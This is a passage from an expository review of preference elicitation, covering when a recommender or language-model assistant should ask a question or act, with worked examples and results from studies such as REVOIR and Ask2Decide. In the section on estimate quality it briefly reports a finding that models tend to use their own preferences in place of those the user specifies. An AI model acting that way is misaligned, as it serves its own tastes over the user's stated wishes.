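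The program usually overestimated the loss, so it tended to ask too many questions. But the worst result at the tighter threshold was more than four times the threshold, because a low average can include large individual losses. If the belief is correct, an expected loss of 0.02 guarantees only that at most one woman in ten loses 0.2 or more. The belief may also be wrong for a woman whose feelings differ from those of everyone in the data, and she is the most likely to get bad advice after two questions.

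### Recommending without probabilities

When an agent has no earlier patients or customers to learn from, it may know only which utility functions are possible. The maximum regret of an option *x* is then

MR(*x*) = max over every possible *u* and every option *y* of [*u*(*y*) − *u*(*x*)]

The agent recommends the option with the lowest maximum regret, called the minimax-regret recommendation.

Viappiani and Boutilier calculate the maximum regret for each of the five hotels. If a guest's weight on comfort could be anything from 0 to 1, it is 0.65 for hotel A, 0.55 for B, 1 for C, 0.75 for D and 0.5 for E. The agent therefore recommends E, although no guest would like E best. E's regret is highest for a guest who cares only about comfort and would get 1 from D but 0.5 from E. The agent recommended B when all weights were equally likely.

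The agent can also use this calculation to choose a question. The current-solution question asks the guest to compare the agent's recommendation, here E, with the option responsible for the largest regret, here D. If she picks D, comfort has a weight of at least 0.375, and the agent recommends B, with a maximum regret of 0.1. If she picks E, the agent recommends A, with a maximum regret of 0.07. Either answer reduces the maximum regret from 0.5 to 0.1 or less, so an agent with a tolerance of 0.1 can stop.

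A comparison of A and D does slightly better, with a maximum regret of at most 0.07 after either answer. These two hotels were also the best shortlist when the agent used probabilities, and Viappiani and Boutilier prove a matching theorem for maximum regret. Define two quantities for a shortlist *S*:

- shortlist regret: the most a person could lose by having to keep her favourite from *S* instead of choosing from the whole catalogue
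- question regret: the largest maximum regret that could remain after she picks from *S* and the agent makes a new recommendation

If she answers truthfully, the shortlist with the lowest shortlist regret also has the lowest question regret, and the two numbers are equal.

The proof follows the earlier one. Question regret is never above shortlist regret, because the agent could simply recommend whatever she picks. Now let *T*(*S*) replace each option in *S* with the minimax-regret recommendation after that pick. If the agent gave her the replacement that matched her pick, she would lose at most the question regret of *S*. If she chooses among all the replacements herself, she does at least as well. So for the best shortlist *S*\* and any other shortlist *S* of the same size,

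question regret(*S*\*) ≤ shortlist regret(*S*\*) ≤ shortlist regret(*T*(*S*)) ≤ question regret(*S*)

For A and D, both regrets are 0.07. E is the best single recommendation, but every pair that includes it has a shortlist regret of at least 0.45. An agent can start from the current-solution pair, D and E, which is quick to find. Applying *T* to this pair gives A and B, and applying it again gives A and D. *T* never makes a question worse by this measure.

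### When proof takes longer than the right answer

Viappiani and Boutilier tested these methods on the 187 rental listings with 50 simulated students. The agent showed three flats at a time, chosen to keep the shortlist regret low. After about 25 questions, its recommendation was already each student's best flat, so the true regret was zero. The maximum regret took about 35 questions to reach zero, so the last ten or so questions only proved that the recommendation was right.

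Proof takes longer because the agent has to rule out every utility function, however unlikely, under which another flat would be better. Researchers running a simulation can see that the true regret is zero, but a real agent can't, so it has to keep asking if it will stop only when maximum regret is zero.

With shortlists of five, the two numbers fell to about 10 and 20 questions. The user clicks far less, but the proof still requires reading about 100 flat descriptions, counting repeats, compared with about 105 for shortlists of three.

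In *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, Wang and Boutilier found a similar delay in a simulated auction. Their agent bid for three goods on a buyer's behalf and asked the buyer gamble questions about the value of each combination. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average true regret fell below 0.1 after 5 questions, while the average maximum regret took about 20. After 40 questions the maximum regret was still about 0.04, although the true regret had been close to zero since question 20. Stopping once the maximum regret is small can therefore save many questions, and the recommendation will usually be much better than the maximum regret guarantees.

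They also found that an agent can stop too early if it judges each question by its worst possible answer. Suppose a person would enjoy exactly one of eight films and the agent can ask about one film at a time. A "no" to the first question leaves seven candidates, and the maximum regret is as high as before. No question guarantees an improvement, so the agent stops. In the auction, an agent using this method never asked more than five questions, and it stopped with an average maximum regret of 0.8 and a true regret of 0.3.

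Wang and Boutilier's remedy is to weight the improvement from each answer by that answer's probability. Asking about one film then has positive value, because a "yes" would settle the matter. They prove that some question always has positive expected improvement while the maximum regret is above zero. The agent uses the probabilities only to choose questions, so the guarantee holds even if they are wrong, though the agent may need to ask more. Good probabilities help a lot. When the agent planned flights for simulated travellers with similar tastes, a rough description of those tastes was enough to bring the true regret to zero within four questions in every run.

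But the guarantee doesn't hold if the student answers a question wrongly. Suppose she would pay 5 francs to save a minute of travel and doesn't care about furniture. The agent shows her flats 1 and 4, and she clicks on flat 4 by mistake. Flat 4 is the best of the seven under every utility function that fits this answer, so its maximum regret is zero and the agent stops. But she would lose 140 francs a month by renting it.

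### Stopping when a large loss is unlikely

An agent can also aim for a high probability that the loss is small, which is a compromise between minimizing the average loss and minimizing the worst-case loss. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026) do this with a procedure called ALEC in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*. The person compares two options at a time and says how many times better one is than the other. With 15 options there are 105 pairs, and ALEC tries to find the best option without asking about every pair.

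ALEC starts with *n* comparisons that link all *n* options, directly or through other options. It uses the answers to estimate a score for each option and rank them. It then has the person compare the current leader with the highest-ranked option she hasn't yet compared it with, updates the scores and repeats. Once she has compared the leader with every rival, ALEC moves on to the second-ranked option.

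The loss is the fraction by which the leader's true score falls short of the highest true score. The probability that this exceeds a tolerance ε is at most

Σ over the rivals *j* of *F*(−(*g*ⱼ + δ)/(*s*√*R*ⱼ)), where δ = −ln(1 − ε)

Here *g*ⱼ is the leader's estimated advantage over rival *j*, expressed as the logarithm of the ratio of their scores, and *s* is the estimated typical error in the answers, on the same logarithmic scale. *R*ⱼ measures how indirectly the answers connect the two options. A single direct comparison gives 1, a chain of four gives 4, and extra routes between the options lower it. *F* is the distribution function of Student's *t*, which accounts for *s* being an estimate. Each term is the probability that one rival beats the leader by more than the tolerance, and the sum of the terms is an upper limit on the probability that any rival does.

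Calvo Pascual and Mazurek illustrate this with seven drinks. After six comparisons, water leads, with twice the score of coffee and four times the score of milk. The person has compared water with coffee directly, but only a chain of four comparisons connects water with milk. With a tolerance of zero, coffee and milk each add 7.4 percentage points to the bound, because the longer chain cancels out water's larger lead over milk. The contributions of the six other drinks add up to 35%. Comparing water directly with tea and then beer lowers the total to 5%, so an agent that accepts a 10% risk can stop after 8 of the 21 possible comparisons.

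In the main test of the stopping rule, ALEC stopped when the probability of losing more than 5% was at most 10%, or after 2*n* extra comparisons. The table gives results from 1,000 simulated runs for each combination of options and noise. In the second column, 1.16 means a typical error makes the stated ratio too high or too low by a factor of 1.16.

| Options | Typical error factor | Average extra comparisons (limit) | Runs that met the 10% bound | Loss above 5% among those runs |
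|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.16 | 14.0 (22) | 68% | 0.4% |
| 11 | 1.35 | 16.4 (22) | 51% | 1.8% |
| 11 | 1.65 | 18.2 (22) | 36% | 7.6% |
| 15 | 1.16 | 20.2 (30) | 70% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 1.35 | 23.7 (30) | 49% | 3.5% |
| 15 | 1.65 | 26.6 (30) | 28% | 9.5% |

Between 28% and 70% of the runs met the bound, and the rule saved 11% to 36% of the extra comparisons on average. The other runs reached the limit first, which is why ALEC also reports why it stopped. Noise makes the agent ask more questions and still leaves it less certain.

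The bound depends on how much noise the agent assumes before it has many answers. When Calvo Pascual and Mazurek started from a lower estimate of the noise, ALEC stopped sooner. But when answers were noisiest, about 17% of the runs that met the bound with this lower estimate lost more than 5%, well above the intended 10%. A designer who doesn't know how consistent people's answers will be should therefore start with a high estimate of the noise.

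Stopping at a different point for each person was only slightly more accurate than asking everyone the same number of questions. That fixed number was at least as large as the stopping rule's average. In most of the 12 comparisons, the two methods found the best option about equally often. The stopping rule was clearly better in three, all with low noise, and never clearly worse. Its main advantage is that the user learns how far to trust the result.

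As with the rental listings, the agent usually has the right answer long before it can prove it. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek also worked out when an option that wins all its direct comparisons is certain to come first once the person has compared every pair. With 11 options, even one that wins every comparison by 9 to 1 is certain to come first only if the answers are about three times as consistent as the usual standard requires. In the simulations, 83% to 96% of the options that won all their direct comparisons came first on the full set, but with 11 or more options, at most 0.2% of these winners met the condition for certainty.

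All these tests used simulated people whose errors were independent of one another. Real people get tired and may repeat the same mistake, so the savings and error rates could differ.

### Letting the person decide

The person knows better than the agent how much another question would bother her, but she may not know how it could help her. Someone who has seen only three-kilogram laptops may stop because she doesn't realise lighter ones exist. Another shopper may keep browsing even though nothing left in the catalogue would suit her better.

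The agent also can't tell whether a person who leaves is satisfied or has given up. But if it always shows the best shortlist and she answers truthfully, her latest pick is already the item it would recommend, so she loses nothing by leaving before it recommends one.

The agent can help her decide by showing her the expected benefit of another question. After she picks flat 4, it could report that one more question has about a one-in-four chance of changing its advice, and that if it does, the new flat would be better by about 43 francs a month on average. She can judge whether that is worth her time without putting a price on her time in advance.

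For most everyday choices, the agent should let the person leave whenever she likes, and otherwise keep asking only while it expects the answers to be worth the trouble. When a large loss would be serious, as with the prenatal tests, it should also limit the probability of such a loss. A limit on maximum regret makes sense when the agent has no reliable probabilities, the answers are reliable, and someone needs a firm guarantee.

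| Stop when | What this guarantees | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| The next question is worth less than it costs | No single further question would repay the trouble of answering it, if the belief is right | Often few, and sometimes none even when several together would be worthwhile |
| Expected loss is below a tolerance | A small loss on average, if the belief is right | 2.3 to 9.0 gambles on average for the prenatal tests, depending on the threshold and age |
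| A large loss is unlikely enough | At most a 10% chance of losing more than 5%, if the model of errors is right | 25 to 42 comparisons on average for 11 or 15 options, including runs that reached the limit without this guarantee |
| Maximum regret is below a tolerance | No loss above the tolerance, if every answer is correct | About 20 gambles for a regret of 0.1 in the auction, and about 35 shortlists of three for zero regret with the rental listings |
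| The person decides | Nothing about the quality of the recommendation | As many as she will answer, which was about eight for those who gave up on the heart-transplant comparisons |

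## Asking or acting in assistants built on language models

A request such as "book a flight to London" doesn't come with a list of options or a set of possible utility functions, so the language model behind the assistant has to estimate what the user might want, how likely each possibility is, how the user would answer a question and how good each result would be for them. Besides asking questions, the assistant can learn by doing the task straight away and letting the user correct the result.

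### Weighing an answer against the user's effort

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have a language model estimate each part of the value-of-information formula:

1. Given a list of possible intentions, the model states a probability for each.
2. For every candidate question, it predicts how a user with each intention would answer. The questions have fixed answers, such as yes or no, so the program can add up the chance of each.
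3. For each possible answer, the program adds the question and that answer to the conversation, and the model states its probabilities again.
4. The program uses these estimates to calculate the value of each question, subtracts a fixed cost for the user's effort, and asks the best question if the result is positive. Otherwise it acts.

They tested this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks. The first two were guessing games. The agent earned 1 point for identifying which of 100 animals was the answer, and 10 points for identifying which of 15 diseases a real patient had, using the patient's conversation with a doctor. In the third task, it saw five of a traveller's past choices and predicted which of three new flights they would prefer. In the fourth, it shopped online based on a request that left out details.

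The alternatives were never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide when to ask, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. Dong and colleagues chose the best number of questions and the best threshold separately for each cost, which gave those two alternatives an advantage. Their method still matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The table gives Gemini's combined results for the two guessing games.

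| Cost per question | Value of information | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 (confidence threshold) |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 (confidence threshold) |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 (fixed number of questions) |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 (confidence threshold) |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never asking) |

The last row suggests a problem with the estimates. An agent that asks only when it expects the benefit of an answer to outweigh the burden of asking should do at least as well, on average, as one that never asks. If it does worse, it either was unlucky or overestimated how much the answers would help.

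The method also looks only one question ahead. If all 100 animals are equally likely, a yes-or-no question raises the chance of a correct guess from 1% to 2%, which adds 0.01 points to the expected score. With a penalty of 0.05 points per question, an agent with accurate probabilities would guess immediately, even though seven questions would identify the animal for a total penalty of only 0.35. With 15 equally likely diseases, the first question adds 0.67 points, so the same agent would ask it. A confidence threshold does not account for this difference in stakes.

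### Acting in order to be corrected

Users often correct an assistant without any prompting. REVOIR, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues published in September 2026, therefore compares asking a question first with acting and waiting for a correction. It estimates

value of acting = value of first attempt + *P*(correction) × (value of second attempt − cost of correction)

Suppose a manager asks for a chart of last year's sales. The assistant assigns probability 0.7 to her wanting a bar chart and 0.3 to her wanting a line chart. The right chart is worth 10 points to her and the wrong one is worth 0. Having to read and answer a question subtracts 1 point, and having to notice a wrong chart and ask for the other subtracts 1.5.

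If the assistant asks first, she gets 10 − 1 = 9. If it draws a bar chart first, she gets 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (10 − 1.5) = 9.55. Acting is better because she always pays for a question but pays for a correction only when the assistant is wrong. In general, if a correction leads to the right result, the assistant should act first when

*P*(wrong) × cost of correction < cost of question

Now suppose the chart goes straight to a client and nobody can recall it. Acting first is worth only 0.7 × 10 = 7, so the assistant should ask. The usual value of information is 3 points in both cases, because an answer raises the value of the first attempt from 7 to 10. An assistant that didn't account for possible corrections would therefore ask in both cases, wasting her time in the first.

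Learning from a mistake also requires the user to notice it. If the manager overlooks a wrong chart half the time, acting first is worth 7 + 0.3 × 0.5 × 8.5 = 8.3, and asking is better again. Acting is a good way to learn what shape of chart she wants, because she can see the shape at a glance, but a poor way to learn which exchange rate she wanted in the calculations, because a wrong rate is harder to notice.

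#### How REVOIR makes the estimates

In the tests on ambiguous questions, a language model generates five interpretations of the request and scores how well each fits the conversation from 0 to 10. The program turns these scores into probabilities. The model then writes five possible questions, simulates an answer to each under every interpretation, revises the interpretations and drafts a new response. It also scores how well each response would suit a user who meant each interpretation.

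Messages carry no penalty up to a word limit that the user sets. Beyond that limit, the penalty rises steadily and equals the value of a perfect answer at twice the limit. To save time, REVOIR calculates the probability that the user would correct a response instead of simulating it. It sets this probability to one minus the probability of the most likely interpretation, which is 0.3 for the chart.

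Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that the same program chooses questions by information gain if messages carry no penalty, corrections are impossible, and the value of the result is replaced by the logarithm of the probability given to the user's true intent. They tested a version that kept the penalty for messages, so they could compare the two criteria with most of the system unchanged.

#### What the tests found

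CondAmbigQA contains 2,000 questions, each with several possible meanings. GPT-4o-mini simulated a user with one of those meanings in mind and scored the final answer from 0 to 1. The table gives the results for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, when the conversation ended at its first answer.

| Method | Questions asked | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 0 | 0.495 |
| Reason before each step, then ask or answer | 3.8 | 0.541 |
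| Information gain, best setting | 5.3 | 0.540 |
| REVOIR, tightest word limit | 1.9 | 0.537 |
| REVOIR, best setting | 5.6 | 0.553 |
| Vote among 20 attempts, then pick the best | 5.6 | 0.564 |
| Receive the right answer and rephrase it | 0 | 0.619 |

The scores differ little, so REVOIR's main advantage is that it needs fewer questions. Two questions gave it most of the gain it could get from almost six. Voting among 20 attempts gave a slightly better score, but sampling on this scale generated up to two to four times as much text.

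When the user could correct an answer, REVOIR scored 0.57 with 3.6 clarifications, counting questions and corrections. The information-gain version scored 0.58 but used 6.9. REVOIR was the only method that used fewer clarifications in total once corrections were possible. GPT-5.4-mini without REVOIR asked few questions at higher reasoning settings, and its answers didn't consistently improve.

The second test, ADAPT, simulates a household robot that prepares meals for someone with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR had examples of other people's preferences and satisfied 56% of the preferences of people it hadn't seen before. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The person couldn't correct the robot in this test, so the result supports how REVOIR chooses questions, but not how it compares asking with being corrected.

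All these users were simulated. When people checked the simulated user's decisions to accept or reject an answer, they agreed with 72 of 89. They agreed with 41 of 57 judgements of answer quality.

### Whom guessing serves badly

An assistant that acts without asking has to guess, and it usually guesses what most people would want. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, model who loses from this. A user has *n* yes-or-no preferences about a result. The assistant asks about *k* of them and guesses the rest, and *B* of its guesses are wrong. The user's utility is

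*U* = *n* − *k* − *B*

A question carries the same penalty as a wrong guess, so asking about one preference is worthwhile only if the answer helps the assistant guess the others.

The model has two groups of users. Members of one group start with "no" for every preference and members of the other with "yes". Each preference then flips with probability *p*. For example, travellers on a budget mostly want cheap activities but may want to splurge on one or two.

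Suppose there are ten preferences and the groups are equally large. If the assistant asks no questions, it gets half its guesses right, for a utility of 5. If it asks one question and guesses that the other nine preferences match the answer, each guess is right with probability (1 − *p*)² + *p*². At *p* = 0.1, utility rises to 9 × 0.82 = 7.4. At *p* = 0.4, it falls to 4.7, because one preference reveals too little about the others. The assistant does best by asking one question when *p* is below 1/3 and none when *p* is higher.

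Now suppose that 90% of users belong to the majority and *p* is 0.1. The table compares two policies.

| Policy | Majority user | Minority user | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing and guess majority tastes | 9.0 | 1.0 | 8.2 |
| Ask one question and follow the answer | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 |

An assistant that maximises average utility asks nothing and guesses wrong nine times in ten for a minority user. Asking a single question would make the two groups equally well off, but each majority user would lose 1.6 points. Park and colleagues point out that an assistant can guess badly for minority users even when it could easily predict their tastes once it knew their group.

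As users who do badly are given more weight, the best number of questions in the model can first rise and then fall. If only the worst-off user counts, asking doesn't help. Any combination of preferences is possible, so some user will always have every guess wrong and get a utility of zero. Asking about everything also gives everyone zero.

That last result depends on each question lowering utility so much. In Park and colleagues' test on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, each question lowered a user's utility by 0.3, and a user who answered all ten still had a utility of 7. Asking four questions gave the highest average utility, but the best number rose to nine and then ten as the researchers gave more weight to the worst-off users.

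Each of the *n* preferences counts equally in this model, and the sushi test involved predicting all ten preferences instead of choosing one dish to recommend. A designer could count only preferences that might change the result. The unfairness would remain, because the best result for most people may still be a poor one for the minority.

### When the answer comes late

In a long task, an assistant can also start work and ask later. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, give the example of an agent that spends 30 steps building a report for calendar quarters before learning that the user meant fiscal quarters. They argue that the value of an answer shrinks with the share of work that already depends on the missing information:

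value at time *t* ≤ value at the start × (1 − share of work committed)

To measure this, they removed information from the instructions for 84 tasks and supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps the task would normally take. The missing information was the goal, an input (such as which data to use) or a constraint. The agent couldn't ask for it. The table shows the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

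| Task and missing information | Told at start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using software tools: goal | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Using software tools: input | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Repairing code: goal | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Repairing code: input | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
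| Repairing code: constraint | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

In the tool tasks, which took 6 to 20 steps, learning the goal 10% of the way through (at the first or second step) raised the success rate by 38 percentage points over never learning it. The benefit fell to 10 points at 30% and was gone by 70%.

Gulati and colleagues conclude that agents should check goals within the first few steps but can ask about inputs until about halfway. The evidence for waiting that long to ask about inputs is weaker. In the tool tasks, the benefit of learning an input fell from 13 points when 10% of the task was done to 3 points at 30%. Gulati and colleagues also say that any answer after the midpoint is worse than none, but in the code tasks even information given at 90% clearly helped. Each row covers only 18 to 31 combinations of task and model, so small differences may be chance.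 A third set, of office tasks, was too hard to be informative, because agents succeeded at most 29% of the time even with full instructions.

The agents rarely asked early enough when they were free to choose. Each model ran 100 office sessions. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of them, and its first question came on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, with its first question on average 50% of the way through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models have since replaced all three, so these rates may be out of date.

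Late answers also affect whether an assistant should ask first or act and be corrected. A user who sees only the finished report can't correct the assistant's understanding of the goal until all the work is done. An assistant can reduce the work it has to redo by showing a small piece first, such as the report's headings and one row of the table. If a sample wouldn't show the user whether the assistant has understood the goal, the assistant should ask before it starts.

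### Asking or recommending in conversation

At every turn, a conversational recommender must choose whether to ask a question or recommend something. Xia, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When and How to Ask*, showed 328 people eight moments from conversations, in which the user's wishes ranged from vague to specific. Early on, most preferred the system to ask about features, such as a film's genre. Later, more of them preferred to react to particular films.

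Xia and colleagues had people label conversations about films and trained a system called COPE on the labels. At each turn, COPE decides whether to ask about preferences, recommend a film or chat. If it asks, it also chooses whether to ask about features, films or both. A component trained for that kind of turn then writes the reply.

COPE ranked the right film in its top ten 31% of the time, compared with 27% for the best earlier system. But a simpler version without the specialised components reached 34% and also predicted the labels better. The full version was better only at telling which of two replies people preferred. Even with the correct labels, COPE reached only 34%, so better decisions about when to ask would add little.

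The labels are uncertain. Agreement among the labellers was 0.24 on whether a turn called for a question and 0.53 on which kind, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The labellers also judged what seemed appropriate, not whether an answer would improve the recommendation.

Bai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Ask to Be Sure*, avoid such labels. After each turn, their program has a language model write five lists of five recommended films. If the lists vary widely, the model is uncertain. The reward for a turn is how much the entropy of these recommendations falls after the user replies. Questions and recommendations can therefore be compared on the same measure. *Ask to Be Sure* notes that suggesting a few films and asking for an opinion can work as well as asking what kind of comedy the user likes.

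Training a small model this way raised the share of simulated conversations that reached the right film from 22% to 28% on one dataset and from 25% to 33% on another. Training with a rival reward, which used the right film and a second model's rating of how interactive the conversation was, gave 27% and 30%. The new reward can be calculated without the right film, so a designer can use it where nobody has recorded one.

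But a model can become more certain without becoming more accurate. For example, a model that kept suggesting the same five popular films would also have low entropy. When Bai and colleagues gave the trained model part of a real conversation and asked for five films, its first choice was right only about 3% of the time on the first dataset.

In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) train a model to reconstruct a user's whole profile. They start with a complete profile, remove one fact at a time from the most specific to the most general, and train the model to ask for the missing fact. The model learns to ask about genres first and then about details such as directors. This order makes the conversation natural, but the training gives equal weight to facts that can change the recommendation and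 facts that can't.

### Learning to ask instead of calculating

An assistant can also learn from the results of past conversations which questions are useful, instead of estimating their value each time. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) does this for image generation. The researchers take a detailed description of a picture, hide up to 15 details and give the assistant a short request based on the rest. The assistant questions a simulated user and then writes a full description. Its reward is the share of hidden details it recovers.

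For each request, the program runs 32 conversations and reinforces those that recover more of the hidden details than average. Details the assistant could have guessed without asking tend to appear in all 32, so they have little effect on which conversations are reinforced. After training, an 8-billion-parameter model recovered 78% of the hidden details, up from 28%, with the same number of questions. Without questions, it recovered about 14% both before and after training, so the improvement came from asking better questions.

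The researchers then tested it with 76 people, who each tried to reproduce six pictures and could stop answering whenever they liked. With the trained model, they gave 2.8 answers per picture instead of 4.9 and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534. The final images and descriptions were also closer to the originals. But the questions were about 21 words longer, so there were fewer of them partly because each one asked for more.

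This is rare evidence from real users, but those users decided when to stop the questions. When the trained model made that decision with simulated users, it stopped too early, and the share of details it recovered was 7 to 13 percentage points lower. Pranav M R and colleagues had trained it to choose questions, not to decide whether another was worthwhile. The reward also counted every detail equally, so the model didn't learn from it that some mistakes would bother a user more than others.

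### How good the model's estimates are

Methods that calculate the value of a question need three estimates from the language model: the probability of each thing the user may want, how an answer would change those probabilities, and how good each result would be. Errors in any of these estimates can make the assistant ask too many or too few questions.

Suppose two intentions are equally likely and a right guess is worth 1 point. An irrelevant question should leave the odds even and be worth nothing. But if the model assigns 70% to the first intention after a "yes" and 70% to the second after a "no", the program will value the question at 0.2 points. Bayes's rule would limit this error because it requires the possible updated probabilities to average out to the original ones and each answer to be more likely under the intentions it supports. When a model generates new probabilities directly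 after each answer, they may not meet these requirements.

Direct tests have found large errors of this kind. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), models gave valid probabilities, but after a few experiments these were far from the probabilities that Bayes's rule gives for the same evidence. The errors cut success rates by at least 30% for every model in both test environments. Letting the models reason first narrowed the gap considerably. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that updates also get worse as an interaction goes on. The correlation between the models' internal beliefs and correct updates fell by more than half by round 10 in simple repeated games, and it fell that much by turn 3 in more complex games. These were games against opponents, but a long interview also requires repeated updates.

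Dong and colleagues compared the probability of the model's top guess with how often it was right. The two matched fairly well for animals but less well for diseases, where mistakes matter more. They suggest that symptoms are harder to interpret.

Estimates of value may be biased towards the model's own preferences. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Yamin and colleagues that models tend to use their own preferences instead of the ones a user specifies. In REVOIR, a single model generates the interpretations, simulates the user's answers and scores the results. If none of the interpretations matches what the user wants, the model's calculations will not show that a question is needed.

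A useful answer can lead to a worse result, because the model then writes a new response, which may be poor. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove a limit on this loss. Suppose results score from 0 to 1, and each draft has an 80% chance of being within 0.05 of the best possible score. If the assistant writes one draft, the expected shortfall is at most 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.24. If it writes five and picks the best, the limit falls to just over 0.05. This assumes the assistant can identify the best draft for the user, which again depends on its own scores.

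Imperfect estimates can still lead to good decisions, because an error matters only if it changes what the assistant does. With the chart that goes straight to a client, the assistant should ask unless it is at least 90% sure. If the true probability is 70% and the assistant estimates it at 50% or 85%, it still asks. If it estimates 95%, it acts, and the expected result falls from 9 points to 7.

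The assistant needs more accurate probabilities when the stakes are higher. If sending the wrong chart would lose the client, a penalty of 40 points, the assistant should act without asking only when its probability of being right is at least 98%. A designer would need a couple of hundred similar cases to tell whether a model that gives a probability of 98% is in fact right only 95% of the time. For serious, irreversible actions, requiring the user's confirmation is safer than relying on the model's estimate.

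## Testing whether the agent learned what the decision needed

An agent can learn a lot about someone and still advise them badly, so a test has to measure both the learning and the advice. A tester can measure learning by the agent's remaining uncertainty in bits, its parameter error (how far its estimated utility function is from the true one), or how often it correctly predicts the person's answers to new questions. To measure the advice, the tester needs the true loss from the final recommendation, the utility of the options shown in each round, and the number of questions. The true loss depends on the person's actual utility function, so the agent's expected loss is only an estimate of it.

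### When learning and advice come apart

Suppose a minute of travel costs the student 25 francs and an unfurnished flat is worth 50 francs to her. With its original belief, the agent recommends flat 1, which is 150 francs a month worse for her than flat 4. It can ask what an unfurnished flat is worth to her, or which of flats 1 and 4 she prefers. The table shows the effect of truthful answers. The third column gives the number of comparisons between two flats, out of 21, that the agent would predict correctly.

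| Questions answered | Remaining uncertainty (bits) | Comparisons predicted | True loss (francs a month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.88 | 15 | 150 |
| Furniture only | 0.88 | 15 | 150 |
| Flat 1 or flat 4 only | 1.00 | 21 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 21 | 0 |

Asking about furniture first removes more than half of the agent's uncertainty but leaves the loss unchanged. If the agent compares the flats first, the loss is already zero when it asks about furniture, so that question only takes up her time. The simulated searches of rental listings also ended with about ten shortlists that changed nothing.

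Predictive accuracy tracks the loss here because the test uses flats that she could rent. If it used imaginary pairs that differed only in furniture, the furniture question would look very useful. But a question wasn't necessarily wasted if the loss doesn't fall right after it. When the agent booked rooms for two friends, the whole benefit came only once it had two answers.

Parameter error can be a poor predictor even of the agent's future performance. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, simulated a self-driving car that learns how its passenger weighs things like speed and distance from other cars. They generated 200 estimates of the weights for each of 40 simulated passengers, and tested how well two measures of error in one traffic situation predicted poor driving in five others. The correlation was 0.92 for how much worse the car's behaviour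 was than the passenger's ideal, and 0.28 for the error in the weights.

They also compared two ways of choosing questions for a robot that moves around a building. Both did equally badly at estimating the weights, so measuring only the error in the weights would not have distinguished them. But the method that looked for large possible losses found the best path in nearly every run within five questions, while the one based on information gain still made large errors in some runs after eight.

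Some researchers still report only parameter error, as *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) does for a simulated decision maker. That makes sense if the goal is to learn the utility function. Sometimes there is no decision to test against. An interviewer recording someone's life story, for example, has no list of options, so nobody can calculate a loss. Asking a language model which facts are worth pursuing is an unreliable substitute, because the 11 models that De Lima and Yang tested in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) often disagreed.

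Testers should take these measurements after every answer. Ryu and colleagues gave a language model two films, one from a simulated user's top quarter and one from the bottom quarter, and had it guess which the user would like better. With only a short profile of the user, it was right 51.5% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 57.4% after one turn of conversation, but only to 61.3% after seven. In free-form conversations between two language models, accuracy peaked at 60.2% after three turns and fell to 56.6% by the seventh.

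### Ask2Decide

A tester has to know the best choice to calculate the true loss. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) meets this requirement with Ask2Decide, a November 2026 benchmark of 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and assigning nurses. Each task is an optimisation problem, so a solver can find the best plan and score any other.

The agent receives a request and some incomplete records. A simulated human operator knows facts that are missing from both, for example that vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00. The agent can question the operator before it submits a plan, but the operator answers only questions about specific objects, so asking "Any other constraints?" reveals nothing. A plan that can't work has a loss of 1. Otherwise, the loss is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, capped at 1.

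The solver also calculates how much harm it could do to leave each fact *h* unknown:

regret of not knowing *h* = min over plans *x* of max[loss of *x* without *h*, loss of *x* with *h*]

Suppose the cheapest delivery plan costs 100 if a road is open and 110 if it is closed. An agent that doesn't know whether the road is open can safely choose only the plan that avoids it. If the road turns out to be open, this plan costs 10% more than necessary, so the regret is 0.1.

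A fact can lower profit without being worth asking about. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup cuts the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same, so not knowing the price causes zero regret. The true price of maltose changes the best blend, and not knowing it causes a regret of 0.093.

The regret also depends on what else the agent knows. In a task about shared rides, the regret for the return time of vehicle 1 is 0.353 if the agent knows only the records and 0.007 if it knows every other fact. For a 25-minute limit on rides, the regret is zero in the first case and 0.141 in the second. Tang and colleagues therefore calculate both values and count a fact as relevant if either is positive.

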